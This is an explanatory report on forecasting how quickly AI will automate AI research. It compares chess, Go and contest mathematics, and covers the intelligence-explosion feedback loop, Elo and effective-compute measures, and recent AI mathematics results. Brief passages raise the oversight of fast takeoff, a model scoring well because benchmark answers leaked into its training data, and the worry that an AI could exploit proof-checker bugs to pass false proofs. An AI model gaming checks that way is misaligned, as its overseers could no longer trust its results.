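# Which past field of AI best predicts the pace of automating AI research

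## Why does it matter which field AI research is compared with?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making artificial intelligence systems more capable and cheaper to run. At the companies that build the strongest models, it consists mostly of experiments. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the work into selecting experiments, which includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and implementing them, which includes writing code, running it and watching for faults. In the typical month it describes, most of a company's computing power goes into one big training run, the long computation in which a new model learns from data. Several teams share the rest. Each team debugs its ideas in tiny runs, does a small run about once a week, and scales up the ideas that still look good, until the best are included in the big run. *Automating AI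 Research* (Clark, 2026) describes the work as repeatedly enlarging some part of a system that performs well and fixing what breaks, with a truly new idea only occasionally.

AI systems already do part of AI research in place of people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and the share of R&D work it did with no more than broad human oversight rose from about 1% in March to 26% by August. Full automation would mean an AI that could build its own successor with no human involved. Clark, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of that by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts it at a bit under 30%.

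### The feedback loop

Automating AI research attracts so much attention because the research produces better AI. If a company's AI systems take over part of the research, the company gets more done each month and finishes a better model sooner. That model then speeds up the research further, so the next one arrives sooner still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good wrote that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase now means a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, and "takeoff" is the period in which it happens.

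Improvements in AI could speed up further AI research quickly because many of them are software. A better training method can go into the next experiment, while a better chip design needs years of manufacturing and construction before it helps anyone. AI labour is also easy to copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Models in one test used roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that fill a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, at companies that now employ thousands. This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than present ones, and nobody knows whether that is true.

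The loop may not accelerate. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power as well as ideas, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run takes three months or more. Chan and colleagues use one number, *r*, to summarise whether research labour grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of discoveries. If *r* is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and if it is below 1, progress fades. The central estimates for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty range for two of them extends below 1. If the central values held and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster than today about a year and a half after full automation. Ord also considers how long each trip round the loop takes, which earlier models left out. Unless that time keeps shrinking towards zero, progress can still speed up a great deal,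 but it cannot accelerate towards infinity as it does in some equations.

### From competent to best

The time AI took to get from good to unbeatable at chess mattered mainly to chess players, but in AI research it affects the speed of everything else, because the better AI gets at research, the more it speeds up its own improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI as good as the best human coder, but faster and cheap enough to run in many copies, would make software progress 5 times faster. They guess 25 times for a superhuman AI researcher, which could do the whole job of the best human researcher and would also be faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. They expect that getting from the coder to the researcher would most likely take people about four years without AI help. With the AI systems helping, their median is under four months.

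They also say these figures rest on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. AI has not yet overtaken the best human researchers, so there is no record of how fast that happens. Forecasters therefore use records from other fields.

A *reference domain* is a field AI has already entered that serves as a guide to how fast AI will advance in another. Forecasters most want to know its *crossing time*, the years AI takes to go from a stated human level to better than the best human. This depends heavily on the starting level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts chess at about 49 years, starting from beginner level. The time would be shorter if it started from the level of a median professional, and the AI that worries forecasters is already well past beginner level.

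### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of skill also comes from chess. Elo ratings, and the many systems modelled on them, rate players from their results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how a match between them will go. A player with a lead of *d* points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half, so a 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten. Human chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to the record of 2882, according to AI Impacts, and the formula gives odds of roughly 160,000 to one between the two.

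The rating scale is useful for forecasting because a 100-point gap means the same at every level and ratings can go higher than the best human's. An AI's progress can therefore be measured in points per year. But ratings are calculated from the results of matches, which researchers don't play, so any rating for them is a guess.

The other yardstick measures what goes into an AI. *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company doubles the computation in a training run and also finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same performance, its effective compute rises fourfold. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, splits computation into the money spent and the computation each dollar buys. Because the increases are so large, people count them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold increase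 is three orders of magnitude.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), computation in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and algorithms have become about 3 times more efficient each year. Together, these raise effective compute by a little over one order of magnitude a year. GPT-4 had five to six orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, which OpenAI released about four years earlier. Over that period, the best models went from writing barely coherent text to fluently answering questions on almost any subject.

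The time AI took to cross a field depends on how far it had to go and how fast its inputs were growing. Measuring the distance in effective compute separates the two. A field that AI crossed while computation was scarce can show a long crossing time even if the distance was modest. Automated research would make the inputs grow faster without changing the distance.

### One year or ten

Suppose researchers had Elo ratings, with the median researcher at a leading laboratory rated 2000 and the best in the world rated 2800, and an AI is rated 2000 today. One forecaster reasons from a field where AI improved quickly and expects it to gain 800 points and pass the best human in one year. Another reasons from a field where AI improved slowly and expects this to take ten years, at 80 points a year.

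Twelve months on, the fast forecast has an AI that would beat the median researcher at odds of a hundred to one. In the slow forecast the odds are about 1.6 to one, which a laboratory might have trouble even noticing. Now add a competitor six months behind. Under the fast forecast the leader's AI is 400 points ahead, ten to one. Under the slow one it is 40 points ahead, close to an even match. (Both forecasts hold the pace steady. With the feedback loop included, the ten years would probably shrink too, by an amount that is itself in dispute.)

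A laboratory with one year could complete perhaps four large training runs in sequence. It would have to decide almost immediately how much computing power to move from experiments to running AI systems that do research, who checks those systems' work, and whether anyone outside the laboratory tests a model before staff use it. Ord points out that bigger jumps between models remove the chance to learn from the harmful effects of intermediate models. A laboratory with ten years would have dozens of chances to learn in this way.

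Governments have a harder time because they act more slowly. Chan and colleagues want mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, independent auditors, and procedures for pausing particular workloads in data centres, but they note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. If the fast forecast is right, a legislature that waits for proof will act too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the pressure by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Acting on the fast forecast when the slow one is right also has downsides. Chan and colleagues mention delayed benefits and badly written powers that a government could use to slow every company except one it favours.

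### Five features

The choice of reference field matters a good deal, so it would help to have a better basis for it than which field comes to mind first. Five features of what happens when an AI attempts something in a field separate the fields where AI progressed quickly from those where it didn't.

| Feature | The question | In the game of Go | In driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | How soon does anyone know whether an attempt worked? | At the end of the game | At once for ordinary mistakes, after a vast mileage for rare ones |
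| Trustworthiness of feedback | How closely does the signal track real success? | The rules settle who won | A trip without a crash may have been lucky |
| Cost of one attempt | What does another try use up? | A little computing time | A car, a road and real hours |
| Cost of an error | What does a failure do? | It loses a game | It can kill someone |
| Clarity of the goal | Can anyone state in advance what counts as success? | Completely | Only in part: safe, lawful, and considerate of others |

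Much of this list comes from people who train AI systems. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily one can check the answers. By Wei's criteria, checking is easy when people agree on what a good solution is, and when checks take seconds, can run in parallel, have little noise, and can rank solutions from worse to better. Sudoku easily meets these criteria, but a new diet doesn't, because it takes a minute to propose and years to test. Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's self-driving work, proposed a similar test in a note that Willison (2025) reposted. He wrote that a task suits this kind of training if one can reset it, attempt it many times efficiently, and reward the result automatically.

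A check can be instant and wrong, so its trustworthiness should be judged separately from its speed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks research fields by the quality of their available checks. Software that verifies mathematical proofs comes first, followed by tests that run a program, then physical experiments and simulators. Human expert judgement is well down the list, and a model's opinion of its own work is last.

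Wei's five conditions don't include the cost of an error, but he discusses it in another essay, *AI research is a max-performance domain*. He observes that a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed with one important result every few years, whereas a defender in football can lose the match with a single mistake.

### The two comparisons

People who compare AI research with games and contest mathematics start by arguing that computers can check much of it. Chan and colleagues call it a mainly digital field with many clear measures of success. They point out that models have improved at mathematics and coding by making their own attempts and learning from which ones succeed, and that AI agents can likewise test whether a change to an AI system helped. Experiments in biology would give slower and noisier results. Kokotajlo and Lifland look instead to the history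 of game-playing AI. If training a superhuman researcher needs new scientific ideas, they expect that people could find them in years rather than decades, because AI researchers overcame many similar barriers in the decade after AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks it may not need to, because so much of the progress in AI has been plain engineering.

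Karpathy argues for driving as the comparison, even though he also supplied one of the tests above. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he points to the years between impressive self-driving demonstrations and a dependable service. He says each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before, and a demonstration shows only the first. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that he tempers his own optimism by thinking about self-driving cars, in remarks reproduced in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reaches a related view without relying on self-driving. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he reports that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten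 percentage points.

Wei's point about failed projects is a fair reply to those who compare AI research with driving, since a failed experiment wastes some computing time but hurts nobody. It is weaker for long projects, where an unnoticed mistake in the second week can spoil all the later work that depends on it.

The disagreement is sharper when the parts of research are considered separately. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes running experiments, where code either works or doesn't and benchmarks return a score, from choosing what to investigate, where no such check exists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers both in one test. It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original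 authors firmly rejected both of the resulting manuscripts. Someone who favours the comparison with games will expect the rest of research to follow, since the engineering was out of reach a few years ago, while someone who favours the comparison with driving will see a very good demonstration that doesn't show the rest is close.

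## How long did AI take to pass the best humans at chess and Go?

AI took decades to master games, though people who expect AI research to be automated quickly often cite them. It took 49 years to get from beginner level to better than the best human at chess, about 38 at draughts, and more than 30 at Go. These figures come from AI Impacts, a project that gathers historical evidence about AI progress, and they depend on what its researchers counted as the start and the end.

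### Start and end dates

| Game | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at about 800 Elo | 2006: Rybka 1.2 has a higher rating than any human | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956: Arthur Samuel's program plays on television | 1994: Chinook takes the world title | 38 |
| Go | Before 1987: programs beat human beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
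| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | 21 |

Chess has the best records, but both dates are open to argument. The figure of 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. For the end date, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, which would mean the crossing took 40 years. The 2006 date uses a stricter test, because a program can win one match without being the stronger player. That year, Rybka's rating of 2902 passed Kasparov's 2851, then the highest human rating. It is also above Magnus Carlsen's later record of 2882.

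Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) addresses the same problem with a short calculation. DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie in May 2017. That October, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. So even if the May version would have won only 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, the October version would have been at least an even match for him.

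The date when AI passed the best humans at draughts is less certain. Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer, so it took the title without having beaten him in a match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as somewhat unreliable. Its evidence that Samuel's program had reached beginner level includes a report that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw a demonstration.

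StarCraft, a real-time computer war game, shouldn't count as a game where AI has passed the best humans. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) describes the level AI reached as "high professional" in one place and superhuman in another. The opponent that DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa mostly agrees with them in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). DeepMind later capped the program's speed at 22 actions every five seconds. That version did better than 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, which leaves about one player in 500 that it didn't outperform.

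### Forty-three points a year

Between 1957 and 2006 the best chess program's Elo rating rose from 800 to 2902, or about 43 points a year. A player rated 43 points above an opponent scores about 56% against them, so at that rate each year's best program would have been only slightly better than the last. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports a similar gain of 37.6 points a year, based on its own history of programs from 1957 to 2019.

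Chess programs kept improving at almost the same pace as they passed the best humans. By July 2020 the top program's rating was 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. Nothing in chess suggests that the level of the best human is a barrier, or that progress speeds up just before programs reach it.

Chess programs spent a large part of the 49 years reaching professional level, which AI Impacts puts at an Elo rating of about 2200. Carlsen's record is 682 points higher, a gap that takes 16 years to cross at the average pace. Those 16 years are a better guide for AI research than the full 49.

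Go programs improved slowly for decades, then very quickly. Thompson and colleagues estimate that they gained about 84 points a year on average from the 1970s on. But DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rates the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 at 3144, and AlphaGo Zero, two years later, at 5185. That is about 1,000 points a year, some twelve times the average, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings use different scales. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, explains that progress had been slow because programmers could write good rules of thumb for judging a chess position, but nobody managed to do it for Go until programs could learn their own.

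### Learning by self-play

The first AlphaGo learned by predicting the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero left out the human games. Its method, *self-play*, goes like this:

1. The program starts with a neural network, a large adjustable function, whose settings are random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a guess at who will win.
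2. Before each move, the program searches ahead by simulating hundreds of continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet explored much. The moves it ends up exploring most are usually better than the network's first choices.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules settle the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its guess about the winner moves closer to the real result, and its move probabilities move closer to the choices that the search made.
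5. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games, which makes the search stronger too.

Training reduces (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖², where *z* is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), *v* is the network's prediction of that result, **π** is the share of the search that went to each move, **p** is the network's own move probabilities, and *θ* is the network's parameters. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. No part of the formula uses human judgments about which moves are good.

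DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which used almost the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random moves in chess and was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 champion engine, after four hours of training. Its chess training took nine hours in all, playing 44 million games against itself. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It passed the leading shogi engine in under two hours. In Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

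The program did this in four hours on 5,000 specialised chips, so a single chip would have taken more than two years.

### Choosing a clock

Chess therefore took either 49 years or four hours. The four-hour figure is a poor basis for a forecast, partly because AlphaZero came 11 years after Rybka, when programs were already superhuman, and partly because it relied on techniques that people had spent decades developing. In the 1990s, according to Silver and colleagues, NeuroChess used a neural network to predict the outcome of games and won 13% of its games against an ordinary program. Two decades later, Giraffe learned by self-play and reached roughly the level of an international master.

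One could instead count the years since the winning method appeared. In Go that gives 11 years if the method began with the search technique that transformed Go programs in 2006, and two years if it began with AlphaGo's first win over a professional. But people only recognise a winning method after it wins. A forecaster in 2006 could not have known that the new search technique would lead to a superhuman program, and nobody can be sure today whether the way companies train language models will produce a superhuman researcher.

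Effective compute is the better measure of pace for AI research because it needs no start date of this kind. Chess shows why the measure has to include better algorithms. *Measuring hardware overhang* imitated old machines by limiting how far Stockfish 8, a modern engine, could search. It found that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a desktop PC from 1994, three years before IBM needed a supercomputer to do it. At its widest, the gap between old and new software was equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in computation.

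Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power, but that figure includes the effect of software improvements over the same years. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives 30 to 60 points per doubling, or about 100 to 200 per tenfold increase, for a chess program that only gets faster hardware. At that rate, the 682 points from professional level to the best human equal 3.4 to 6.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Leading AI models have recently gained a little over one order of magnitude a year, so they would cover the same distance in about three to six years, compared with 16 in chess.

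This estimate relies heavily on chess. It counts the computation a program uses while playing, whereas effective compute for language models refers to training, and researchers have no real ratings as chess players do. It also works less well when a new method arrives. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs but only 49% in Go, where AlphaGo brought a sudden jump in strength. Still, a forecaster can adjust this estimate if effective compute starts to grow faster or slower, which isn't possible with a figure in calendar years.

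### Is the human range narrow?

The estimate depends heavily on how many points each tenfold increase adds, a question close to the centre of an old dispute between Grace and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* argues that the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to the village idiot, because all human brains have the same parts in much the same arrangement. Many readers concluded that if AI development follows the same scale, an AI might take decades to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once.

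Grace replied that AI took about four decades to pass through the human range in chess and two in backgammon. She also thought that a general AI would probably improve gradually if its many separate skills each did. But she gave a reason to doubt this, based on human brain size. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, so a doubling might add two standard deviations of intelligence, which she put at very roughly 300 Elo points. She called the correlations behind this problematic but suggestive. If AI gained 300 points per doubling of effective compute, it would gain the 682 points in about seven months at the present rate of growth.

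The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data. His *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explores several ways the argument and the data could both be right.

One of them is Grace's own idea, set out in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. Every generation gets new harmful mutations, and some of them make people worse at thinking. Breaking a random part of a machine also makes it worse, but that doesn't show how hard the machine was to design or improve. This seems right, and it undercuts the argument that AI should cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. But it doesn't predict a slow crossing, so the record of games can't do much to confirm it. Alexander objected that the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still looks far bigger than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein.

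Alexander also suggested that brains evolved for other purposes and handle chess as awkwardly as a computer would handle sums if it had to do them inside a video game. Some people overcome this much better than others, which would make the human range in chess unusually wide. If so, AI should cross the human range faster in tasks brains do naturally, such as seeing. Image recognition fits this prediction. According to AI Impacts (2020), AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on the ImageNet test, although that is a shorter distance than from beginner to world's best. Alexander pointed out that driving is a counterexample, because it also uses natural abilities, yet self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers.

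Another possibility, which has since gained the most support, was that AI is far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, so its average stays in the human range for a long time. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed people and AI models on one scale of test results. With all the tests included, average people ranked above experts, because many of their scores came from tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. The lab had to remove eight such tests to get a sensible order. On the remaining technical tests, the best models passed the average person in December 2022 and the domain expert in May 2025, and the trend line reaches top performers in October 2027.

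That crossing would have taken a little under five years, much less time than in chess but far from overnight. The estimate relies on only two to four human scores for most groups, and exam questions are tidier than real work. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance, but added that crossing it took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

Alexander's last suggestion was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even modest differences between people are large. AI would take a long time to cross the human range, but intelligence would be easy to scale up, since evolution got from apes to humans quickly. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He admitted that chess engines hadn't behaved like this. AlphaGo Zero came closer to this pattern. DeepMind doubled the depth of its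 network and trained it for 40 days instead of three, and the resulting program beat the strongest earlier AlphaGo by 89 games to 11.

### What the games provided

AlphaZero's speed depended on advantages that few fields offer. It had the complete rules of chess, so it could work out the position that any sequence of moves would lead to, and a simulated game was as good as a real one. The rules also gave an exact score at the end of each game, and playing another game took almost no time or compute. Self-play provided an opponent of the right strength at every stage. In mathematics, proof-checking software later gave AI a similarly exact score.

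Even a game is harder for AI when one of these advantages is missing. StarCraft has exact rules and a clear winner, but players can't see everything their opponent is doing. AlphaStar first trained on replays of professional matches, and its speed-limited version came close to the best players without clearly passing them.

AI research lacks an accurate simulator. Researchers have to train a large model to find out what a new training method does to it, and a team manages only about one small run a week. A learning method that needs millions of attempts can't use experiments this slow, but it could use smaller pieces of research that a computer can check in seconds.

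The problem in a game is also fixed in advance, so the history of chess can't show how fast AI will get better at choosing what to investigate. Checkmate always means a win, so that history also can't show how AI copes with a misleading score, such as when a model does well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training data.

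## Why did contest mathematics fall so quickly, and did research mathematics follow?

AI went from a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad to full marks in two years. Four months later, it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants get six problems and two sessions of four and a half hours each, as Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) explains. They must write full proofs, and each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

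### Silver, gold and full marks

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two of the company's programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad and scored 28 points. Gold started at 29, and 58 of the 609 human contestants reached it, according to the technology site The Decoder. But experts first translated the problems into formal languages that a computer can check, and the programs then ran for two to three days, while the students had nine hours.

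A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) entered an advanced version of its Gemini model without that help. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, kept to the contest's time limit and scored 35 points for five perfect solutions. Maginative (2025) describes the model's method as "parallel thinking", or exploring several lines of solution at once. OpenAI also announced 35 points that week, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Both companies used general-purpose "reasoning" models rather than special mathematics programs, as The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports. These are language models that write out long working before they answer.

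In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced the first perfect AI scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, as NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports. The contest is now too easy to measure further AI progress.

### Learning from marked attempts

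These systems owe much of their skill to *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*. It resembles the self-play that trained AlphaZero, with a marker in place of an opponent:

1. The developers give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check.
2. The model writes many attempts. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker marks each attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
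4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the attempts that succeeded and less likely to write the ones that failed.
5. The improved model moves on to more problems, including some that used to be too hard for it.

In the simplest version, each attempt moves the model's parameters *θ* in the direction (*r* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(attempt). Here *p*(attempt) is the probability that the model writes that attempt, *r* is its mark, and *b* is the average mark on that problem. Suppose 4 attempts out of 64 succeed. Then *b* is about 0.06, so the update makes each success more likely with a weight of 0.94 and each failure less likely with a weight of 0.06. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

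The model therefore needs problems at the edge of its ability. Self-play supplies these automatically, but in mathematics somebody has to provide problems ranging from easy to hard. AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, trained on millions of them. Contest mathematics suits this kind of training because decades of old problems exist, an attempt takes only computing time, and a wrong answer harms nobody.

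The checker grades only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. Over many attempts, though, good habits such as trying small cases or abandoning a dead end appear more often in the successful ones, so training strengthens those habits too.

### What Lean adds

Comparing final answers is a crude way to mark mathematics. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. Human experts can mark proofs, but they are slow.

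Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs as code, solves this for proofs. A small program within it, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. Mathlib, a library that the Lean community maintains, supplies the definitions and standard theorems. An AI can thus write a million proofs overnight and have a computer check them all, and a guessed answer fails without a valid proof.

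Lean also lets mathematicians accept a proof from an author they have no reason to trust. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four things they checked before vouching for the AI proof of that hypothesis:

- The formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
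- The proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several other checkers, in different programming languages, also accepted it.

Kernel bugs are a real worry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that they have let people prove that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit them to prove something false. But in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) he also observes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results without Lean certificates and, so far, none with them.

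A Lean check covers only the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a proof that OpenAI had published both as an article and as Lean code. The two didn't correspond, so the successful check gave readers no assurance about the article.

### From contests to open problems

Before the gold medals, AI had contributed to research mathematics only in small ways. In the first half of 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions, on 67 research problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have reached any one of these results with a few months' work.

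A year later AI was still behind the best mathematicians. Then the results came very quickly.

| Date | Result | Months after the first gold |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | The best model solves 6 of 10 new research-level problems | 11 |
| August 2026 | Claude, Anthropic's model, fails to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improves a related result | 13 |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI model settles the Navier–Stokes problem | 14 |
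| October 2026 | Claude refutes the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses; OpenAI releases more than 370 results | 15 |
| November 2026 | Claude and a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis; Anthropic and OpenAI prove VP ≠ VNP | 16 |

The June test used problems the models could not have seen, and none of the models matched top mathematicians, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. By September, OpenAI had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

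The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he quotes her as saying that the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

The 3SUM problem is to tell whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the quickest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used this to argue that many other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, show that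 the assumption was false. They present methods that take *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps, and credit Claude with the discovery. The first method's saving is too small to notice in practice, at less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers.

People improved on this one quickly. Six weeks later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different fast 3SUM method that takes about five pages to explain.

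VP ≠ VNP is a simpler analogue of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. It compares two quantities computed from an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers. The determinant adds up many products, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and there is a shortcut for computing it quickly. The permanent is the same sum with every sign a plus, and computer scientists had conjectured since the late 1970s that it has no such shortcut. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the result. Anthropic's proof shows that any method of computing the permanent with additions and multiplications needs at least about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant *c*. A fixed power *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), so the new bound eventually exceeds every such power. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker exponent of 5/4. The best known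 method takes about 2^*n* steps, so an enormous gap remains between it and the new bound.

### How people and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a simple formula estimates that number. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate can't be off by much more than a million, and a similar limit holds at every other size.

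In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff chose the problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and asked Claude to make a serious attempt at it. Claude failed, but it raised a lower bound on the fraction of the relevant points that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

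Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then worked on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude far outpaced him. The proof needed a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and Claude suggested using √*X* of them for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the full proof on 16 November, about six weeks later.

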